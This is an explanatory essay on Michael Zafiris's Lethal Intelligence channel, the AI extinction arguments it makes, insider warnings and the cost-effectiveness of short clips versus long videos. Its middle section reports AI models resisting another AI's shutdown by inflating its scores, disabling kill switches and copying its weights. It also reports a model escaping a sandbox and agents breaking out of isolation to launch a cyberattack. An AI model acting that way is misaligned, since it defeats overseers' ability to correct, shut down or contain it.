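# Lethal Intelligence's short clips and social media posts on AI risk

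## Lethal Intelligence, its maker and its long guide

Lethal Intelligence is a video project by Michael Zafiris about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to human survival. Its main work is the Lethal Intelligence Guide (the Guide), a long animated YouTube introduction to the subject. Zafiris also publishes short videos and social media posts, including animated excerpts and clips of AI researchers and company leaders voicing concern. Since summer 2025 he has co-hosted a weekly news show, *Warning Shots*, with John Sherman and Liron Shapira.

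An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described it in a 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could destroy everything humanity might still do. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs would also count. A superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The worry is that companies will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

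Public documentation of the channel is thin, so it is hard to establish its founding date, Zafiris's own statement of its purpose, or the Guide's script, length and exact release date. The Guide probably dates from 2024 or earlier. Shapira links to it in the notes to an episode of Doom Debates, his interview and debate show, as "the ultimate animated video introduction to AI x-risk" (existential risk). *Sitemap* (Shapira, 2024) lists that episode, a debate with the online commentator Roon, among the year's output, so the Guide was already online by then unless he added the link afterwards.

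Zafiris's reasoning is easier to follow in the episode notes for The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots*, where the network quotes some of his remarks and paraphrases others. Arranged in order, his remarks from spring 2026 make up most of the standard case for existential risk from AI. The Guide is an introduction to that case, so it presumably covers much of the same material at greater length.

### The argument as Zafiris makes it

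The argument starts with AI systems that improve AI systems. If each version helps build a better one, progress could quickly get far ahead of human researchers. In March the hosts discussed a small example, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) running for two days. It tested 700 changes and picked the best 20.

Zafiris thinks this process would make national rivalry pointless. He said so in April, after a White House official accused China of distilling American models, which means querying them on a huge scale and training a cheaper copy on the answers. Once systems can improve themselves, Zafiris argued, it will not matter whether they are American, Chinese or open source. "Uncontrolled intelligence doesn't care about passwords," he said. His argument assumes that developers will lose control of such systems. Someone who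 expects developers to keep control will think it matters a great deal which country has the systems.

One reason to expect a loss of control, according to Zafiris, is that a smarter machine will not necessarily be a wiser one. His example was a Florida criminal investigation into OpenAI over a user who had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT about planning a school shooting. He argued that it is no comfort to say a smarter system would refuse, because intelligence makes a system better at carrying out a plan, whatever the plan is for. Philosophers call this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

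The thesis is sound, but it shows only that a very capable system could have terrible goals, not that training will produce such a system. Developers train their models to refuse requests like the Florida user's. To argue from the thesis to extinction, Zafiris also has to show that this training is unreliable.

His best evidence came from an experiment that the hosts discussed in an April 14 episode. Researchers put seven leading AI models in a simulated workplace and told them that another AI was about to be shut down for poor performance. Nobody asked the models to intervene, but according to the network, all seven did, by inflating the other system's scores, editing files to disable kill switches, or copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to safe servers. One model, Gemini Flash, disabled its own shutdown mechanism 99 percent of the time when another AI was present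 and 2 percent of the time when it was alone.

Zafiris compared current AI safety to Swiss cheese, in which developers stack up written instructions for a model's behaviour and an unforeseen goal slips through the holes. The gap between 99 and 2 percent supports him, because the surroundings alone changed the behaviour and no developer can list all possible surroundings in advance. It is much less clear whether the gap helps predict what a superintelligence would pursue, because a model trained on human writing may have been repeating a familiar story about loyalty to a colleague. Shapira, who is no optimist, said on the same episode that the personality of today's models has limited predictive value.

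A more general reason to expect resistance to control is that staying on helps with nearly any job. A system that runs a warehouse, for example, can't ship anything once somebody has switched it off. Money, computing power and internet access are also useful for nearly any job. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

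Zafiris illustrated the idea with a story about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was then withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. A researcher left it running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and went out to eat a sandwich. The model got out and sent the researcher a message. Zafiris compared this to locking a dangerous creature in a laboratory cage, walking to the park and finding it beside you on the bench. He thought the system was starting to treat walls as problems to solve.

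It's a very good story, and it leaves out the detail that matters most. If the researcher had told the model to try to escape, then the escape shows alarming skill but not disobedience. If nobody had told it to, Zafiris's reading is much stronger. The network's account doesn't settle which it was. (It is not a careful technical source in general: the same notes describe OpenBSD as a Linux distribution, which it isn't.)

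A rogue system would also need a way to act in the physical world to threaten everyone, and Zafiris points to robots. In April the hosts discussed a Chinese humanoid robot that had run a half marathon faster than any human on record, a year after comparable machines could barely walk. Zafiris concluded that the hardware now works and that the software is improving even faster. Once the two are combined, he expects robots to build other robots and run whole supply chains, and he does not think this is decades away.

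In May he returned to the theme after SoftBank announced data centres that robots would build and operate with no people involved. He recalled a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, in which computing hardware ends up covering the planet without anyone having planned it. Still, a half marathon tests legs, balance and batteries, not the hand skills a robot needs to build other robots, and SoftBank had only announced a plan. Zafiris's argument may not depend on robots, though, because software with money can pay people to do physical work.

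The last step in the argument is that there may be no second try. People often compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble, but Zafiris thinks the comparison is too comforting. The world lost some search engines and online shops when that bubble burst, whereas a system that can plan, deceive and improve itself would be far harder to recover from.

Societies mostly make technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. This stops working if the first serious failure takes power away from the people who would fix it. If smaller failures come first, there is time to learn, and the name *Warning Shots* suggests that they will. In the notes to The AI Risk Network's *Coding Is OVER*, an episode from early 2026, the producers asked viewers which warning shot would finally make society slow down.

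### *Warning Shots* and the week's news

*Warning Shots* differs from the rest of Zafiris's output in format and ownership. The Guide covers the subject in one long sitting, while a short video or post usually has room for a single point or quotation. *Warning Shots* falls in between, with episodes from March to May 2026 that ran 29 to 38 minutes and covered several news stories each. It appears on The AI Risk Network's channel, so its audience differs from that of Lethal Intelligence.

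One of his co-hosts, Sherman, is a former journalist with Peabody and Emmy awards who also presents The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, a podcast on human extinction from AI aimed at "regular people". The other, Shapira, debates regularly. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (Shapira, 2026), he debated a live audience, arguing that superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first superintelligent systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. On the show, though, he often defends everyday uses of AI, while Zafiris argues against them.

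Zafiris discussed several subjects in the May 5 episode. Senator Bernie Sanders had brought American and Chinese scientists together in Washington to discuss extinction risk, and critics on the right accused him of giving away secrets and using AI to promote socialism. "Politics is the fog machine obscuring the bigger fire," Zafiris said. He also objected to a plan by US regulators to use AI in air traffic control, saying that language models hallucinate (produce confident falsehoods) 30 percent of the time in that field. The network cites no study for the figure, and such rates vary a lot with the model and the test. His objection would hold even if the rate were much lower, because air traffic control can tolerate almost no errors.

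Zafiris is not hostile to AI itself. In the same episode, the hosts discussed AI systems that outperform emergency doctors at triage and detect pancreatic cancer three years before doctors can. Zafiris admitted that he uses AI for medical advice and said, "Today it's a miracle. Tomorrow we're just along for the ride."

That remark points to a second route to catastrophe, which doesn't involve an AI escaping from a sandbox. In late April the hosts discussed a plan by the United Arab Emirates to run half of its government operations through AI agents within two years. Shapira saw little new in this, because officials already use AI heavily. Zafiris worried about where it leads. The agents' decisions are fairly minor now but will become more important as the systems improve, and with each function that a government hands over, the public has less chance to change its mind. Shapira calls the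 end point gradual disempowerment, when machines can do everything and most people have nothing left to contribute. Under the definition above, that would be an existential catastrophe if people couldn't take the power back, even if nobody died.

Zafiris and Shapira disagree more sharply about jobs. In episode 44, a few weeks later, Shapira argued that the economy grows when workers become more productive, as it has for two centuries, and that wages on average follow. Zafiris asked how the extra money would reach a person whose work an AI now does, whether through a universal basic income or taxes on the companies. If it doesn't, he argued, that person stops spending and the economy weakens. He had made a related point about household robots in May: if robots do all the work, customers have no wages to buy robots with. This argument is incomplete, since the robots' owners would still have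 an income and a government could tax it. But his question about who would make them share remains. Shapira conceded that the endgame is "a scary situation".

### Whether he calls for a pause or a ban

*Warning Shots* has put both ideas to its audience. In an autumn 2025 episode, The AI Risk Network presented "ban superintelligence" as a possible rallying cry for the movement. In the notes to *They Know This Is Dangerous... And They're Still Racing* (2026), its producers asked viewers whether AI development should pause even if others refuse to. However, the network does not quote Zafiris making either demand in its notes on the spring 2026 episodes.

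He has supported putting obstacles in the way of AI development. In late April the hosts discussed an 18-month moratorium on new data centres in Maine and similar proposals in at least 12 other states. All three supported slowing things down in principle but had doubts about the mechanics. Such a moratorium makes computing power scarcer in one place. It is much weaker than a pause, which would stop developers from training more capable systems for some period, or a ban, which would forbid them to build a superintelligence at all.

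Zafiris's argument for it was about fairness. People who live near a data centre face higher electricity prices and give up water and land, while others collect the profits, so he thinks they have good reason to object. This complaint is reasonable, but it is separate from extinction, and a company could address it by providing cheaper power and a new water main.

Shapira granted that it is somewhat inconsistent for America to restrain itself while China does not. Zafiris's remark about passwords suggests an answer, which is that winning the race gains nothing if nobody can control what it produces. He also said in episode 44 that Anthropic's new valuation of nearly a trillion dollars would push the company to ship faster and leave safety for later. Someone with these two views could easily want governments to halt the race, and Zafiris may well want that. The network's own requests to viewers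 are milder. It asks them to subscribe, donate and visit an action page of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

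## What the short clips argue, and whether quoted warnings support it

The clips of people talking are the easiest of Lethal Intelligence's short videos and posts to check, because each has a named speaker and viewers can usually look up the original.

*Curb your AI safety*, a video post on Lethal Intelligence's Substack newsletter, shows AI safety researcher Rob Miles in an excerpt from the computer science YouTube channel Computerphile. In early 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Miles described his fear of an arms race in AI development. In such a race, each company hurries because its rivals do, and safety work gets whatever time is left.

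Zafiris's project adds a title, a few sentences and two links. The sentences give Miles's profession and the video's date and origin, and say that in 2025 "his worst fears seem to have turned into reality". The title plays on the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, whose theme tune people online like to add to footage of somebody about to fail. The joke is presumably that Miles asked for caution and got the opposite. The links go to the channel's long explainer and to Miles's own YouTube channel. The clip's running time is hard to establish, and there are too few dated examples of the animated excerpts and text posts to tell which themes recur.

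According to this post, Miles feared a race and one followed. He was right about the race. In September 2026 a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused the two companies of racing straight to superintelligence. The researcher also pointed to a July incident, described in The Washington Times (2026), in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

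But "worst fears" goes too far, because the worst outcome of a race would be a superintelligence that nobody can control, and that hasn't happened. Miles's record is a good reason to trust him about how companies behave under competition, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone's predictions about how the race ends.

### The argument from an insider's warning

A warning about AI safety is more striking when it comes from somebody who builds the technology, because people expect AI safety researchers to be worried. The clearest recent example of such a warning was a series of text posts.

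On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. According to Coxon, executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

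Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Two days after the resignation, the news site Zeteo gathered nine such warnings in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Much like a reel of clips, the article gives each person's name, employer and a few alarming sentences. The editors asked what had taken everyone so long, and whether it wasn't Hubinger's job to make the missing plan.

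ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, makes the same kind of appeal in *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*. It lists the world's three most-cited AI researchers as signatories of a 2023 warning, then adds "even the CEOs of the leading AI companies".

The word "even" implies that the danger deserves attention because the speaker knows the technology and says it may kill everyone despite having reasons not to alarm the public.

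The appeal to quoted warnings is strongest as an argument about probability. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and judges that an insider is three times as likely to speak up if the threat is real. After a warning, the odds go from 2:98 to 6:98, or about 6 percent. The multiplier should be larger when the speaker has more to lose by giving the warning, since few people would accept a loss to spread a false alarm. A 6 percent chance that everybody dies is more than enough to deserve attention, even though it is far too low to show that everybody will.

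The insiders know the technology, but their expertise supports some of their statements more than others. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, he is describing the state of his own field, and hardly anyone is better placed to do so. Anna Wang, who moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said much the same about AI that improves itself. Hubinger's 10 percent, by contrast, is a forecast about a machine that nobody has built. Working on today's models gives him much less of an advantage there, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. The lack of a plan is therefore better evidence than the forecast.

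Some of the speakers have more reason to keep quiet than others. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger and Wang still work for a company that was planning to sell shares to the public, and it must be uncomfortable to say publicly that its product might kill everyone. Their colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once the share sale brought in billions, which is a fair question because such a promise is easy to make before anyone has to keep it. Miles studies these dangers for a living, so he has no obvious reason to keep quiet, and his clip relies on his expertise rather than on any reluctance to speak.

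The speakers' own words also need careful reading. Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs, and "could" can mean anything from an even chance to one in ten thousand. His deadline was the end of the decade, three or four years away, while Hubinger's was ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". This isn't false, since Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post, but a reader could easily conclude that Hubinger puts the chance above 10 percent by 2030, which he never wrote.

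### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. In *AI could kill all humans!*, Jim Stewartson (2026) described them as the "psyops" of a "chatbot industrial complex". Stewartson was running an AI games studio in 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that his chatbot had become sentient. Google fired Lemoine, but Stewartson says OpenAI and Anthropic embraced the myth of a hidden being inside the machine and built on it.

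He also points out that the investor Peter Thiel was an early backer of Yudkowsky's institute and that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud, invested $500 million in Anthropic. While Coxon was on television, Anthropic released a paper with three scenarios for the economy in 2030, and none of them was negative for growth.

Others direct the charge at video makers. In the video *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, a software professional asks whether channels such as SciShow and Kurzgesagt are acting as the industry's "PR arm".

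Most of the people with the most AI to sell have played down fears about it, which is evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Elon Musk is the main exception.

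The video makers' funding doesn't fit the theory well either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow. ControlAI's agenda was to stop the industry from building its most ambitious product. But the newspaper also reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the wider AI safety movement, so Stewartson is right that the technology and AI safety worlds overlap.

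His suspicion is more reasonable when an executive is speaking. Sam Altman warned about extinction in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. By November 2023, when the company had a hugely successful product, he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He may have changed his mind, or fear may have been useful for attracting idealistic engineers and donors but awkward once the company had customers. Either way, a clip of a chief executive should count for less as evidence, whether the executive is warning about the risk or playing it down.

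Coxon doesn't fit the theory well, because he quit and told the public that his employer was behaving irresponsibly. Stewartson points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about two months, which limits what he can have seen there but doesn't suggest that he was promoting the company.

Stewartson's better argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. He compares belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across the board) to a fundamentalist religion with its own messiah and End Times. Sincere people can share a mistake, especially if they read the same writers and work in the same few offices, so nine warnings are not nine separate pieces of evidence. If they were, and each tripled the odds as in the example above, a person who started at 2 percent would end up above 99 percent after reading one Zeteo article. That would be an unreasonable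 response to warnings from people at three companies, several of whom were replying to the same thread.

None of this shows that the insiders are wrong. Jim Stewartson's follow-up, *No, Chatbots Are Not Going to Kill Us* (2026), dismissed the panic as "pure science fiction". To show that, he would have to find a fault in the reasoning about self-improvement and control, and who paid for whose institute is not evidence of one.

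### Who is missing from the reel

Zeteo picked its nine experts because they were alarmed. A list made this way will be unanimous whatever the rest of the field thinks, and so will a feed of worried researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks they are badly mistaken. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises a 2025 interview in which Hinton discussed the disagreement openly, but a thirty-second clip of his fears would have no room for that discussion.

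In *AI doom rabbit hole*, David Truss (2026) describes spending part of a day in November watching clips of AI experts. Truss is a blogger who is wary of prophets of doom because his father was one. The experts put the probability of human extinction within two to five years at anywhere from 5 percent to above 33 percent. He came away shaken, and told his readers to pick any AI leader they respected and look for similar clips. Readers who picked LeCun or Huang would have found few, if any.

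Truss then questioned ChatGPT, which cited a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. Their median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 percent, and the mean was 16 percent. A chatbot is a poor source for statistics, but these figures are worth checking because a broad survey is the right way to find out what a field thinks. If they are correct, the lowest expert estimate in Truss's clips matches the survey's median but has a far shorter deadline. The higher mean suggests that a minority of researchers give very high odds, and clips of those researchers are the most gripping.

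The same survey provides the best answer to the complaint about selection. If the typical researcher puts the chance of permanent catastrophe at one in twenty, the danger deserves attention, and the clips are right about that. A channel about a danger doesn't have to give half its time to people who see none. The selection is misleading only if viewers conclude that experts agree on the high numbers, or that they agree at all.

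### What disappears in the cut

Cutting a quote down to a short clip causes the most trouble when the quote gives a P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people who give a figure mean that literally everyone dies, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation. A figure also needs a deadline, and often a condition, such as whether governments act. A clip that shows only a face and a percentage leaves out the definition, the deadline and any conditions.

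In July 2025, Hinton estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate for human extinction. He may not have changed his mind, because catastrophic harm includes many outcomes that people survive, but the two clips shown side by side without labels would suggest that he had become half as worried.

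Headlines can also distort a warning. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI appears in Zeteo's collection under a headline about experts warning that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon". His post begins by saying that he doesn't know his probabilities for literal extinction. He is clearly frightened, and calls the pace of development terrifying, but he was writing about many ways in which AI could go badly. According to ControlAI's headline, experts say that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The statement they signed calls for making the risk of extinction "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the risks are equally large.

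A longer example comes from PauseAI, a separate campaign group. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* lists warnings from AI companies' leaders and investors. It introduces Altman as "yes, the CEO of OpenAI who builds ChatGPT", and quotes him calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Altman did write that, and he meant it as it reads. But he wrote it on his personal blog in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding and more than seven years before ChatGPT. The introduction makes it sound as if the head of a company with a famous product is admitting what he thinks of it now. His 2023 remark was far more optimistic, though more recently he has sounded uneasy again. He told Axios in September 2026 that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and "we are just sailing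 in unknown waters". The quotation accurately conveys the danger Altman saw in 2015, but it is misleading as a guide to the position he has taken as OpenAI's chief executive.

Clip makers can easily fix this with a label such as "Sam Altman, 2015", which takes up little of the screen. The Miles post gives the year, the occasion and the name of the original programme, so a viewer who doubts the excerpt can find the rest. Every quotation leaves something out, so the useful test is whether the missing part would change a reasonable viewer's conclusion.

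By that test, the most famous line of Coxon's thread, about dying by the end of the decade, holds up fairly well as a statement of the danger, since he didn't take it back in anything else he wrote. It gives a poorer idea of what he thinks people can do. Someone who sees only that line misses his proposal that American AI companies agree on a slower pace, which he argued incidents like the July breakout had made more realistic. He didn't think the United States was on track to prevent a global race, though.

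## How far short clips travel and what they achieve compared with long videos

It is hard to establish how many people watch Lethal Intelligence's clips or the Guide, or follow the channel, but easier to see who recommends them. Shapira (2025) promotes the Guide alongside his debate with an exercise scientist and social media personality, *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira*. PauseAI's *Learn why AI safety matters* links to the channel and its website, and *Media channels*, a directory of AI safety outlets updated in March 2026, also lists the channel.

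Some of Israetel's fitness fans may have first met the subject that way, but people who read a PauseAI resource page or a directory of AI safety outlets are already interested. In *scaling ai safety awareness via content creators*, a 2025 funding proposal, the French AI safety group CeSIA counts Lethal Intelligence among the "pockets of excellent resources", along with Miles, Kurzgesagt and the animation channel Rational Animations, but says that they generally reach "isolated and already convinced audiences". That can't be right about Kurzgesagt, since CeSIA itself estimates that some of its videos average around five million views. It is more believable about Lethal Intelligence, because few people would click on a channel with that name unless they were already interested in the subject. Clips can reach other people because feeds show them to users who weren't looking for them.

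### What a view measures

A view of a short video can last a second or less. Since March 2025 YouTube has counted a view every time a Short (its name for short vertical videos) starts to play or replays. X has used a threshold of two seconds with half the picture on screen. People usually choose a long YouTube video from its title and thumbnail, and many of them keep watching. 80,000 Hours (2025), a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that the first long video on its channel AI in Context had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, an average of more than nine minutes per view. The video dramatised AI 2027, a forecast about the arrival of superhuman AI.

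Clips can still get a lot of views. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who cuts other people's interviews into clips for TikTok and YouTube, got 2.6 million views in two weeks of August 2025. Nearly half came from one clip, in which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt discusses automation, AI agents and AI that improves itself. A clip of Yudkowsky saying that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence got 68,000 views. The most viewed clip that Trazzi listed for the next two weeks was about jobs and got 300,000. Zafiris's channel is about extinction, and Trazzi's results show that a large total for AI clips doesn't mean many people heard about that risk.

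Length is only one influence on a video's reach, and perhaps a minor one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel had together received just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, who makes mini-documentaries about AI risk for his channel Species, said one of his videos did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views.

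### Why some people prefer clips and others long videos

The two sides argued in September 2025 in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a forum post meant to evaluate AI safety videos the way GiveWell evaluates global health charities.

People who favour clips mostly want to reach those who have heard nothing about AI risk. One commenter argued that a clip may be the only AI safety material a TikTok user ever sees, and that watching it will bring more such material into their feed. Another, Michael Dickens, thought that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Austin Chen, who worked on the study, agreed that clips are relatively good at introducing the subject, but thought they were worse at persuading people to act and at informing those already in the field.

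His colleague Marcus Abramovitch asked, "when have you ever taken action due to a 0.1-1 min video?" Spartz said he had decided against short videos for the same reason. He thought their makers could hardly get an audience to buy a product, let alone join a protest. He pointed to the many people in AI safety who say Miles's videos brought them into the field.

Abramovitch had some evidence for this. He asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. Long videos can therefore change careers, but his sample can't show how often, because he found most of these people at a regular social event and at Mox, a San Francisco venue popular with people in AI safety. Miles had also been making videos for about ten years, while Trazzi had been posting clips daily for only about three months, which is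 not long enough for many viewers to change careers.

### Attention per dollar

The study, which also ran in a newsletter as Chen and Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranks video makers by how much attention they get for each dollar. Its basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch then adjusts for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

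Qa is a rating of the audience, with 1 for a random person in the world and higher values for people with more influence or money. Qf is a rating of how important the message is and how well it gets across, with an average Miles video set at 1. Qm measures how much the rater agrees with the message, from −1 to 1, so someone who wants AI to go faster would give most of these channels a negative score.

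Abramovitch collected views and lengths with a script and assumed that people watched a third of each video, unless the maker sent him better figures. He counted the makers' own time as a cost. Good channels delivered 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By his calculation, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from channels that earn money and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, "not from long podcasts or short-form videos".

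For short videos, that conclusion rested on Trazzi's clips, and Trazzi said the study had understated their viewing time by a factor of about ten. He counted 4.15 million viewer-minutes between June 15 and September 10, 2025. At Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000, that is about 160 minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the study. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for minutes and received only views. The corrected figure is higher than the average of roughly 120 minutes per dollar that Mox later used to advertise a fellowship for video makers.

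The figure of 160 minutes per dollar isn't adjusted for quality. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality rating of about 0.1, which reduces the figure to 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi first rated them 2, but halved that to 1 after another commenter objected. His final rating leaves the figure at 160, just inside the range for good channels. Whether clips are a poor or a decent investment therefore depends almost entirely on these subjective ratings.

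Abramovitch rated Trazzi's audience at 2, which looks low. Abramovitch said that income is a decent rough guide to the value of an audience, which would put the average American at about 7. A third of Trazzi's TikTok viewers were American, so they alone would bring his audience rating above 2 even if all other viewers were rated zero.

The rating for how well the message gets across is harder to judge. Abramovitch gave the clips 0.1 and *The Cognitive Revolution*, a long interview podcast, 0.5. Trazzi answered that most of his viewing time came from clips of two to four minutes, which he said make their point more crisply than an average minute of podcast. That is plausible, since he picks the best minutes. But people half-watch a feed, and a clip often leaves out the context. It seems right to rate clips somewhat lower, though nobody in the argument had tested what viewers understood.

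Miles, like Trazzi, offered corrections. He said that the study had overstated his funding more than threefold and left out his videos for Computerphile, so that it underrated him by a factor of at least 12. By the end of the discussion, Abramovitch was making only "a very weak claim" that videos of 5 to 30 minutes are better.

Dickens ranked the same creators by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36, Miles with 7 and Doom Debates with 1. Lethal Intelligence isn't in the ranking. This measure has the opposite fault, because somebody who swipes away after a second counts as much as somebody who watches for half an hour.

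This comparison of both measures uses later figures for AI in Context and adds a long video by Trazzi about a hunger strike at Google DeepMind.

| Videos | Views per dollar | Minutes watched per dollar | Minutes per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's clips | 217 | 160 | 0.7 |
| Trazzi's hunger-strike video | 6 | 12 | 1.8 |
| AI in Context, first video (AI 2027) | 56 | 525 | 9.4 |
| AI in Context, second video (the chatbot Grok) | 16 | 145 | 9.3 |

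The costs aren't strictly comparable, because the figure for the hunger-strike video covers only contractors and the figure for the clips leaves out whatever other people spent filming the interviews. Still, long videos range from 12 to 525 minutes per dollar, and the clips fall well inside that range, so the success of a particular video seems to matter more than its format.

The hunger-strike video also shows why minutes watched can be a poor measure of a video's effect. It had about 87,000 views, but Trazzi thinks its main effect was on one viewer, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who said a couple of weeks later that he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi infers this from messages from friends at the company, which is thin evidence.

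### How much the later minutes are worth

One commenter on the forum post compared 20 million views of short clips, at 25 seconds each, with 500,000 views of long videos, at 30 minutes each. The clips total about 8.3 million minutes and the long videos 15 million, so the long videos achieve almost twice as much if every minute is worth the same.

The commenter preferred the clips anyway, and a small change in the assumptions would support that choice. Suppose that minutes after a certain point in a video add nothing. If that point comes about 17 minutes in, the long videos and the clips each provide 8.3 million useful minutes. If it comes any earlier, the clips provide more.

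The decline could be more gradual. Suppose each doubling of the time someone watches multiplies the value by a fixed amount. If that amount is 2, every minute counts equally and the long videos win. At about 1.8 the options tie, and below that the clips win. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes falls off only slightly, but 1.8 is only slightly less than 2, so even his view could favour the clips here.

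The example favors the long videos by assuming that viewers watch all 30 minutes, which few people do. If viewers watched a third of each video, as the study assumed, the long videos' total would be 5 million minutes, and the clips would come out ahead even if every minute counted equally.

The figure of 20 million views also overstates how many people the clips reached, because one person can watch many clips. Chen pointed out that he had no data on how many different people were watching. Someone who has already seen forty 25-second clips has spent nearly 17 minutes on the subject, so the next clip does not introduce them to it.

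What a clip achieves also depends heavily on what the 25 seconds contain. A viewer can learn in ten seconds that Geoffrey Hinton is frightened of AI. Explaining why systems with very different goals might all resist being switched off takes several minutes, and a viewer who sees only half of that explanation may get very little from it. Clips should therefore be better at conveying warnings than the arguments behind them.

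Spartz offered advertising prices as a more objective test. He estimated that a view of a short video brings in 10 to 100 times less from ads and sponsors than a view of a long one, and took this as a sign that short videos influence people less. But a view of AI in Context's first video lasted about 13 times as long as a view of Trazzi's clips. Per minute watched, advertisers would be paying about as much for clips as for long videos at the low end of Spartz's range, and about an eighth as much at the high end. Spartz's own earnings also suggest that extra length has diminishing value. His 40-minute video made about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video $4, although this partly reflects how many ads YouTube inserts.

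### What viewers do afterwards

Following a channel is a small step for a viewer. Trazzi's most-watched clip had 1.4 million views. By TikTok's figures, 15.5 percent of viewers watched all of it, and about 11,000 people followed him, equal to 0.8 percent of its views. AI in Context gained 197,000 subscribers from its first video, equal to 2.2 percent of its views.

The order reverses for followers per minute watched. Trazzi had about 18,000 TikTok followers by early September, roughly one for every 230 minutes of viewing, while AI in Context gained one for every 430. Following an account takes only one tap, though, and neither figure is for Lethal Intelligence.

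Trazzi hopes for what he calls "progressive exposure", in which his followers keep running into the subject until some of them do something about it. As an example, he says he felt he had absorbed AI 2027 only after listening to a long interview, reading the whole forecast and watching two long videos. This is a good argument for repetition, but he didn't start with a clip. He also named a technical writer who had left MIT to work on AI safety as the kind of person clips could reach, but she replied that she had never used TikTok.

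Another creator, the YouTube channel Siliconversations, has better evidence that its viewers acted. It explains AI risk with stick figures, and in May 2025 it released a video urging viewers to email their political representatives through a tool built by ControlAI. Trazzi reported in the forum comments that about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, a rate of 2.5 percent. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but led to fewer emails, a rate below 0.15 percent.

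Trazzi's explanation is that the first video was entirely about sending the email, while the second discussed AI risk in general and left the request to a link. Siliconversations' regular viewers may also have been keener to begin with. Both videos were YouTube explainers, so the comparison doesn't test clips against long videos. It does suggest that a single, insistent request for a specific action can matter more than a huge audience, and a request to send one email would fit into a clip.

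Another reason to include a request is CeSIA's warning that frightening messages can leave people defensive or paralysed unless they also learn what they can do. Zafiris's post of the Miles clip gives an interested viewer more to watch but nothing to do about the danger.

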